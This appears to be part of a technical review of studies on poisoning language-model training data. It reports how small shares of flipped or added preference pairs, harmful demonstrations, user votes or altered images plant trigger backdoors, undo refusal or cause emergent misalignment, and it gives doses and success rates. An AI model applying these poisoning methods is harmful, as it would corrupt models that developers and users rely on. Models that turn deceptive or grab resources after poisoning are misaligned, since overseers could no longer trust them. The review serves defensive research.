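Choosing which pairs to poison helped less in RLHF. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness, the results were close to those from random pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the selected pairs did slightly less damage to the reward model than random ones, and at 3% they did somewhat more. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning make it harder to poison efficiently by selecting pairs, but they did not test this. An attacker would also need to know which model the developer will train, because the most influential pairs differ between models. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with either.

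A smaller $\beta$ made the backdoor in Llama 2 stronger, as the slice calculation in the previous section would predict.

Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels on ordinary prompts for Mistral 7B and found that flipping a selected 25% of pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Even randomly chosen poison with a trigger was more effective than selected poison without one. The likely reason is the competition from correct labels described in the previous section. Tens of thousands of correct labels in a harmlessness dataset counteract flips without a trigger, but no clean pair contains the trigger.

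### Harmlessness as collateral damage

Poisoning a much smaller share of the data, with no trigger, can still weaken harmlessness without reversing it. The clearest evidence comes from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack designed to avoid this effect. The researchers wanted a model to write longer answers, which cost users more, while remaining safe enough to escape notice. Using LLaMA-7B (2023) and a preference dataset of about 330,000 pairs with harmlessness labels, they flipped 5% of the labels, trained a reward model and ran PPO. In one version, they selected flips that favoured length and had little effect on safety. In another, for comparison, they flipped random pairs in which the rejected answer was the longer one.

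| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% random flips towards length | 73.5 | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% selected flips | 85.6 | 69.0% | 9.9% |

The random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, as judged by a separate classifier, but changed the reward model's accuracy on safety by no more than a tenth of a point. A developer who checked only the reward model would have seen no problem. The selected flips reduced the reward model's accuracy slightly more but did less harm to the final model. Wang and colleagues note that a more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a safer language model.

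Another backdoor was meant to lengthen answers only to questions of one common form. It lengthened those answers from 65 to 81 tokens, but it also lengthened other answers from 62 to 71. The share of harmful answers rose more on prompts without the trigger (from 8.5% to 14.3%) than on prompts with it (from 1.9% to 2.6%). When ordinary prompts resemble the trigger, an attacker may fail to produce a model that behaves normally without it.

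In a final variation, flipping 5% of the labels, chosen to favour exclamation marks, raised the share of answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%. This behaviour was far easier to instil than a willingness to do harm, perhaps because few of the clean labels counted against it.

### Brand mentions without a trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs to two datasets instead of flipping existing ones. They wanted to make a model mention one of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative tone, without a trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (1%) and 2,000 to the 44,000 in Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). The language model was FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022. Some of the poisoned answers also went into its SFT data, so the results do not isolate the effect of the poisoned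 comparisons.

The experiments covered 24 combinations of six targets, two tones (positive and negative) and two datasets (Anthropic's and Stanford's). Attacks succeeded in 18 of them, where success meant that the share of answers mentioning the target in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds of best-of-N. On Anthropic's data, positive mentions of each of the six targets appeared in at least 95% of answers, and on Stanford's data the same was true for four of the six. Negative mentions were harder to produce and never appeared in nearly all answers. In five combinations, the model produced the intended mention in at most 3% of answers.

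The control was a reward model trained on the same data without the added pairs. Both the control and the poisoned models matched the original human preferences in about 72% of test pairs. But in 80–95% of comparisons, the poisoned models scored an answer with the planted mention higher than the answer people had liked best.

These figures are not necessarily more alarming than the 5% that RLHF needed for a jailbreak, because the experiment did not test refusal and mentioning a soft drink does not conflict with anything in the clean data.

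### Twenty-two models under the same attack

These studies differ in model, dataset and training method, so comparing them cannot show which models are more resistant. *POISONBENCH*, published at ICML 2025, tested 22 open models against the same two attacks. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each was trained with SFT on clean data and then with DPO on poisoned pairs, and each had a control trained the same way on clean pairs.

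The first attack poisoned 3% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a trigger was present. Success is the increase in the percentage of answers that mention the target, compared with the control. The second attack poisoned 5% of the 61,966 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset, using flips to lower a single quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, when the trigger was present. Success is the drop, in points, in a separate reward model's score for that quality. The table gives averages over the four targets and the four qualities, for model families with more than one size.

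| Family | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions (points) | Loss of quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| | 1.5 | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| | 3 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| | 7 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| | 14 | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| | 32 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 | 36.8 | 24.5 |
| | 14 | 81.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| | 13 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| | 9 | 0.7 | 26.9 |
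| Gemma 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 20.1 |
| | 9 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| OLMo | 1 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| | 7 | 15.0 | 17.3 |

Model size had no consistent effect on mentions. Larger Qwen models were mostly more vulnerable, while the larger Llama 2 was far less vulnerable than the smaller one. The larger model lost more quality in every family, though this may be partly because better models have more to lose. The smallest Qwen 2.5 lost 36 of its 46 points for helpfulness and the 14B version lost 53 of its 65, about four fifths in both cases. Neither column gives developers reason to rely on size for protection, though none of these models is close in scale to the leading commercial systems.

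Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. The first attack had almost no effect on Yi 1.5 9B, and even with up to five passes over the poisoned data, mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 points. Yet the model's loss of quality was above average. Results also varied by target within a single model. Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump in 86% of triggered answers and Tesla in 6%. Changing only the trigger, with Tesla still the target, raised that model's result from 5 points to 97. A single success rate therefore applies only to the target and trigger tested.

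Truthfulness and honesty were harder to damage than helpfulness. Across the 22 models, the loss was 21 to 58 points for helpfulness, 2 to 20 for truthfulness and 0 to 12 for honesty.

*POISONBENCH* also gives each attack a stealth score, which is 100 minus the change in the targeted behaviour on prompts without the trigger. Most scores were above 98, so a test without the trigger would have shown almost no change. But Llama 2 13B scored only 83.8 with Starbucks as the target. About 16% of its answers mentioned the company without the trigger, compared with about 25% with it, so the trigger only partly controlled the behaviour. For Phi-2 with immigration as the target, the change was 7 points without the trigger and 9 with it.

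The stealth score also does not measure side effects when the trigger is present. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' triggered answers to 100 prompts with the answers that people had preferred in the original dataset. On harmlessness, Qwen 1.5 14B won 63% of these comparisons after clean training and 30% after the attack that promoted mentions of Trump, although that attack did not target harmlessness.

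### Does a tiny dose have a large effect?

From runs with 0.01% to 5% of the pairs poisoned, *POISONBENCH* infers a "log-linear relationship" between dose and effect, and concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formulas it fitted do not support that conclusion. For Llama 3 8B and mentions of Tesla, the fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned fraction of the pairs. With no poison, the formula gives 0.06%. At $r=0.1\%$ it gives 0.07%, and at 3% it gives 4.5%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2, so growth is fast in relative terms. But it starts from almost nothing, and a dose of one in a thousand leaves the model practically where it was.

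The same holds for all six fits in the paper. The last column of the table is the measured share at 3%.

| Model and target | Fit, no poison | Fit, 0.1% | Fit, 3% | Measured, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 0.07% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 0.34% | 0.36% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tesla | 0.06% | 0.07% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Trump | 0.78% | 0.94% | 189% | 86% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, Tesla | 0.06% | 0.07% | 6.5% | 65% |
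| Qwen 1.5 14B, Trump | 0.30% | 0.36% | 71% | 83% |

At 0.1% poison, the largest predicted increase is about a fifth of the original rate. At 3%, one of the fitted formulas predicts that more than 100% of answers will mention Trump, and another's prediction is too low by a factor of ten. The formulas therefore roughly describe how quickly the effect grows, but they predict it poorly at any particular dose.

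The description of the fitted curves is also inconsistent. A footnote to the graph of these results describes both axes as logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph would be a power law, $\log f = a\log r + b$, in which doubling the dose always multiplies the effect by the same factor. But the published formulas use $r$ rather than $\log r$, so they are exponential curves. The two shapes differ most at small doses, where a power law falls towards zero and an exponential levels off at the model's normal rate. The unpoisoned models did occasionally mention Tesla (5 times in 8,552 answers for Llama 3 8B), so the exponential is at least more sensible near zero.

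### Triggers that never appeared in training

A backdoor may respond to more than the exact trigger in the poisoned data. In one *POISONBENCH* experiment, every training prompt included a line stating the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3%. Llama 3 8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on test prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 on prompts dated 2024 or 2025. It scored 28 and 32 on prompts dated 2026 and 2027, years that did not appear in the training data. Qwen 1.5 14B scored about 63 on the earlier years and between 18 and 19 on all four later years. Using software version numbers instead of years produced a similar pattern, with a smaller drop for Llama.

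The *POISONBENCH* result supports the claim that the models learned to give worse answers to prompts above some point on an ordered scale, and that they extended this rule beyond the training examples. This is narrower than the paper's interpretation, which presents the result as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once in use. A developer who removed known triggers from a dataset still could not list every prompt that would activate such a backdoor.

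Generalisation was much weaker for a trigger with no natural order. When the trigger was a short question, six paraphrases reduced Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording.

### DPO and its relatives

DPO variants use different loss functions, and some might be less sensitive to bad labels. *POISONBENCH* compared five methods on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's data, using triggered flips against helpfulness in one set of tests and against harmlessness in another. The harmlessness tests are the benchmark's most direct evidence on safety behaviour, because their score estimates whether an answer is safe.

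| Method | Triggered loss of helpfulness | Triggered loss of harmlessness | Stealth, helpfulness | Stealth, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 98.1 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 91.1 | 99.1 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 91.0 | 99.8 |

IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one, lost the least when the trigger was present. It also had the lowest stealth score for helpfulness, meaning that the helpfulness of its untriggered answers changed by 21 points. The score measures only the size of the change, so it is unclear whether those answers became worse. rDPO, which corrects for a known rate of random label flips, did slightly better than plain DPO on harmlessness and no better on helpfulness, which is unsurprising because these flips were far from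 random. All five models still lost at least 15 points of harmlessness.

The training stage that was poisoned mattered more than the choice of loss. For three models, *POISONBENCH* also planted the mentions during SFT, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Average success was 86 to 97 points, whereas poisoned comparisons had produced 3.6 points in Phi-2, 43 in Llama 3 8B and 82 in Qwen 1.5 14B.

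### Votes from ordinary users

All the attackers so far could edit a dataset. Hilel and colleagues tested an attack without a trigger, in which the attacker had only what any chatbot user has, a prompt box and buttons to vote an answer up or down. They trained Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from votes on individual answers instead of from pairs.

The first attack aimed to plant a false belief about an invented animal. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than a normal one in 5% of test questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker who could write the answers directly, instead of voting on the model's output, reached 97%. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed near 60%.

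They then planted false financial news, varying the number of poisoned and ordinary ratings over hundreds of training runs. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, 1,000 poisoned ones raised the preference for false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same number of poisoned ones raised it from 32% to 73%. So five times as many ordinary ratings weakened the attack only moderately. However, this was a weak test of the defence, because the ordinary ratings came from a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained and were not about the subjects of the headlines.

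In a third test, the share of cases in which the model preferred code with a security flaw rose from at most 3% to 53%. Hilel and colleagues attribute this to a few hundred ratings, but they report using 5,000 examples with 40% poisoned, which is 2,000 poisoned examples.

The experiments show that votes alone can change what a model treats as true, as well as its style. It is less certain how far this applies to a commercial chatbot, because one account would have to supply a large share of the ratings on a subject, and the test measured only which of two answers the model gave a higher probability. None of the three targets was refusal.

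### Correct labels and altered images

Checking the labels on the poisoned pairs would catch most of the attacks described so far, but not the one in *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026). This attack targets models that take both images and text. It leaves every prompt, answer and label in the poisoned pairs correct and changes only the images, too slightly for people to notice. The attacker needs the weights of the model that the developer starts from, which are public for open models.

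The work, from October 2026, uses open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. After DPO on the poisoned pairs, the models made specific mistakes on new, unaltered images. The results below are attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last column gives the effect of ordinary label flips at the same dose for comparison.

| Mistake | Poisoned fraction | Clean training | Altered images | Label flips |
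|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump identified as Joe Biden | 2% | 0.0% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

Random changes to the images had almost no effect, so the attack succeeded because of how Jian and Yang computed the changes. The models still recognised Biden, blue cars and green lights, and their scores on two general tests of visual question answering barely changed. Larger models were again not reliably more resistant. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, the 8B Qwen model made the car mistake in 86% of cases.

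The label flips in this table had no trigger and succeeded at poisoning rates of 2–5%, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues needed about 25% to make a model generally harmful without a trigger. The studies differ in almost every respect, but the contrast fits the slice calculation, since poison aimed at one narrow question competes with few correct labels. Because misnaming a politician is not a failure of refusal, a closer test would aim untriggered flips at a single kind of harmful request and measure refusal on that kind alone.

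## Experiments with corrupted example answers

A bad demonstration trains the language model directly, with no rejected answer to counterbalance it and no reward model in between. This may explain why *POISONBENCH* found it easier to plant mentions through demonstrations than through comparisons. Most experiments with bad demonstrations take a finished chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on at most a few thousand examples, so they do not show what happens when a developer's own SFT data contain poison and preference training follows.

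### Ten harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on very few examples could stop models of that year from refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five passes over the data. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

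| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. A different set of ten examples, with no harmful content, raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2.

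All the training examples in these runs were poisoned, so the results show how few examples can undo refusal in that setting, not what a small poisoned fraction does. Qi and colleagues also added demonstrations of refusal to the 100 harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful responses was 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100, which was still far above the original 1.8%.

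A trigger largely defeated this protection. When the 100 harmful examples all contained a trigger and the 100 refusals did not, the rate of harmful responses was 4.2% on ordinary requests and 63.3% on triggered ones. The refusals counteracted the poison only on prompts similar to those in the refusal examples, much as clean comparisons do in preference data.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also used ten examples, all synthetic and harmful, to train a somewhat newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). It tracked the directions in the model's internal activity that control refusal, and found that activity along those directions weakened and the directions themselves moved.

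### Small fractions and larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested much smaller proportions of poisoned data in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned (at most 100 examples). They fine-tuned 24 open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of dataset. One mixed compliant answers to harmful requests into passages from books. Another mixed in news commentary hostile to Joe Biden, and the third mixed secure code with code that contained a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

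They scored answers to the harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how specific, convincing and free of refusal the answers were. After five passes, this score had risen by an additional 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more. The corresponding figure was 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor, though the latter was not statistically significant.

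Contrary to the general trend, larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. This may be because the smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the relationship between model size and harmful behaviour was statistically significant on all three datasets after five training passes.

These results fit poorly with *POISONBENCH*, where model size had no consistent effect on planted mentions. One reason could be that Bowen and colleagues' scoring rates larger models as more susceptible when their answers are more specific and convincing, even if they comply no more often than smaller models. They also measured each model's change from before fine-tuning, which includes any effect of training on the books alone.

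Although the dose was only 2%, the harmful examples made up all of the data that bore on whether to refuse, because passages from books contain no refusals. In a developer's own SFT set, refusal demonstrations would partly counteract the harmful examples.

Harmless data without refusals may still dilute the effect. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trained an undefended Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples that mixed maths problems with harmful demonstrations. The model's harmfulness score was 2.2 with no harmful data, 16.2 with 10%, 57.3 with 30% and 71.3 with 50%. The 100 harmful examples among 900 maths problems did modest damage, whereas the same number on their own had brought Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 80%, though the models and tests differ, so this comparison is only rough. With 10% harmful data, accuracy on the maths task fell only from 41.1% to 39.9%, so a developer who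 checked only accuracy would have little reason to worry.

### Wrong answers in one subject

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on bad answers in one narrow subject produces bad conduct in others.

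In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the finding to eight further subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions in each subject, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so screening data for obvious mistakes may not prevent the problem.

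Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests does not seem to be enough to produce this behaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. That model behaved badly in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned until they trained it on incorrect answers. It then became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version had.

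To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

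The change was easy to reverse. The model fine-tuned on insecure code returned almost to normal after 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, but the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

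### How much of the data has to be wrong

All the answers in those datasets were wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The character feature was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the test questions still looked normal. These thresholds are far above the doses that plant a backdoor, and the researchers caution that they are not a lower limit for poisoning in general.

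Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's training data from 10% to 90% in code, finance, health and law. The paper is relevant to claims that 10–25% bad data causes a sharp decline, but its statements conflict. In the abstract, they write that this share badly damages performance in the subject being trained but leaves moral alignment intact. In the results, they call the effects on both performance and alignment insignificant, and report noticeable moral misalignment only above 75% wrong answers, with no effect for code. In the discussion, they write that dangerous outputs rose tenfold at 10–25%.

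They also used the original GPT-4o as the "100% correct" data point instead of training a model on only correct answers. Any harm from fine-tuning itself would therefore look like harm from wrong answers. The results on moral alignment are broadly compatible with the high thresholds found at OpenAI, but the paper is not good evidence for a threshold at 10%.

Other behaviours may change with a smaller share of corrupted data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data and measured honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that, in experiments of this kind, 1–5% of misaligned examples was enough to cause substantial dishonesty. This finding does not contradict the OpenAI result, because a model can become less honest without promoting crime or expressing a wish to control people. *Not All Misalignment Is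 Alike* (2026) is a benchmark that measures such behaviours separately.

Results also depend on how the model is tested. *CANARY* (2026) used a technique that amplifies the changes made by fine-tuning, and detected harmful output on 4 of 30 prompts when 7.5% of the data were harmful medical advice, and on 8 of 30 when the share was 20%. Neither a harmless change of style nor random text produced any harmful output.

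*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations can behave well on standard questions but badly on prompts with particular cues, so ordinary tests can miss the misalignment. On some questions, GPT-4o's conditional misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can greatly shift the apparent threshold. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He tested each model with reasoning switched on and off. He also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, at the higher percentages.

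One test measured how often a model declined offers to expand its own resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. The first three rows of the table show the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. The last two rows show harmful answers to medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Harmful share of demonstrations | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
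|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Declines, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Declines, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until 90% of the data were harmful, but the same model with reasoning off gave clearly worse answers at 50%. Its 4.7-point fall at 25% was not statistically significant. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, reduced the change at 75% from 21 points to 5.

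Fewer than 2% of replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so the model was rarely forming a bad plan and then hiding it. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may mostly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more chance to influence the answer. Whatever the explanation, a developer who tests only the default setting could approve a model that misbehaves when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

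### Does emergent misalignment replicate?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then scored its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one.

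Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, stopping early kept 75% and 87%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions could not be inspected, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

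This supports the view that emergent misalignment from code comes partly from training too long. That explanation does not extend to bad medical advice, which misaligned all 12 open models. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task learning on average, and early stopping never avoided it at 90% retention. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that reckless medical advice is close in meaning to their test items on harm and safety, so the test partly measures what they had trained the models to do.

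Kaplan's test of self-interested behaviour has nothing to do with health, but medical training still changed scores on it by 31 to 43 points in models with only 8 or 9 billion parameters. The finding that small models resist therefore seems specific to insecure code.

Early stopping is also a doubtful defence against poisoning. Schreiber and Goldstein decided when to stop by comparing each model with a matching model trained on secure code. A developer who does not know which examples are bad cannot train that second model.

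Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the results depended heavily on incidental properties of the data. An apparent change in how models responded to repeated cycles of misalignment and repair came largely from differences in answer length.

### Harmless data as a control

A poisoning experiment needs a comparison with the same amount of clean training, because harmless data alone can weaken refusals. In a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, one pass of training on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%.

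In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets and typically 1,600 examples per run. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

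Whether a model crossed the 10-point line depended mostly on the type of data. Three of the datasets contained general or coding instructions, and 81 of the 90 models trained on them crossed it. The other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions, and only 3 of the 48 models trained on them crossed it, all versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on maths. Changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

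The right control therefore depends on the clean data mixed with the harmful examples. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, the model trained on only the maths problems scored 2.2, so the rise to 16.2 at the 10% dose is probably due to the harmful examples. If the clean data were general instructions, a rise of the same size could come from that data instead, and a single run at each dose would not be enough to tell which was responsible.

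Kaplan included a matched control, in which Qwen was fine-tuned on correct medical advice. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. The drop attributable to the harmful content is therefore 16 points when measured against the control, compared with 25 points when measured against the original model. With reasoning off, training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate by 31 points. The test had only 35 harmful requests, so these figures are imprecise.

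Studies of emergent misalignment also need a comparison with models trained on harmless data. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences, one set about aesthetics and the other about bodily waste. A common scoring method classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that an earlier study reported for models trained on deliberately misaligned code. Rates of this size therefore do not show that malicious content caused the misalignment.

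### The step between recognising harm and refusing

A model could stop refusing either because its internal states no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because they still do but the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Measuring the refusal rate is not enough to tell which has happened.

Cao and colleagues separated them with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to tell whether a request is harmful. They trained the probes on each original model and then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe worked, they compared its scores on the two kinds of request:

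$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Dividing a fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains after fine-tuning. They calculated this share at the end of the user's request and at the last position before the answer begins.

| Share of the original separation that remains (median) | End of the request | Just before the answer |
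|---|---|---|
| Models with weakened refusal | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Models that kept refusing | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the models' representations of harmful and harmless requests were as separate as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. They had moved further in models whose harmful compliance had risen more (the rank correlation between the rise and the remaining separation was −0.87). Within a single model, the requests that received a harmful answer had moved furthest.

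Some change before the answer is normal, because fine-tuning acts directly on how answers begin. A control probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy at that position, but its losses tracked refusal much less closely. On requests from sources outside the probes' training data, the separation in models with weakened refusal fell to 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 before the answer. The contrast between the two positions is therefore slightly less clear than in the main figures.

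*DataShield* (2026) found a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning. A measure of perceived harmfulness barely changed, while a measure of compliance increased much more.

The pattern also appears with poisoned data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful demonstrations. Their refusals failed, but probes could still identify harmful requests, with an AUC above 0.97 in the later layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This evidence is somewhat weaker because the researchers trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, which shows that the information is still present but not that it is in the same form.

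Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for this similarity in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that an example's effect depends on the change in behaviour it demands. A harmful demonstration trains the model to answer a request it would have refused, and a harmless one does the same if the model would have wrongly refused that request. In their experiments, training on such harmless examples sometimes led the model to answer harmful requests too, and sometimes affected only its responses to the training prompts. If they are right, a filter that removes only harmful text would leave some of the damaging examples in place.

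A few refusal examples may restore so much safety partly because the model does not have to relearn which requests are harmful. But the probe results are correlational. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal, or whether reversing that change would restore it.

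## Whether poison survives later training, and whether its share or its count matters

Most of the experiments described so far ended with the poisoned stage. But developers usually follow fine-tuning on demonstrations with training on preference data, which might undo the damage. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and with Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. During supervised fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then ran DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

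### A backdoor that clean training seemed to remove

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal demonstrations (90 examples) gave an attack success rate above 90%, with almost no harmful answers when the trigger was absent. DPO and PPO on clean data each reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models. When 4% of the refusal demonstrations were poisoned, the rate was still 0% after DPO on clean data.

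The backdoor returned when the researchers also poisoned some of the preference pairs with the same trigger.

| Poisoned refusal demonstrations | Poisoned DPO pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 630) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 840) | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 420) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |

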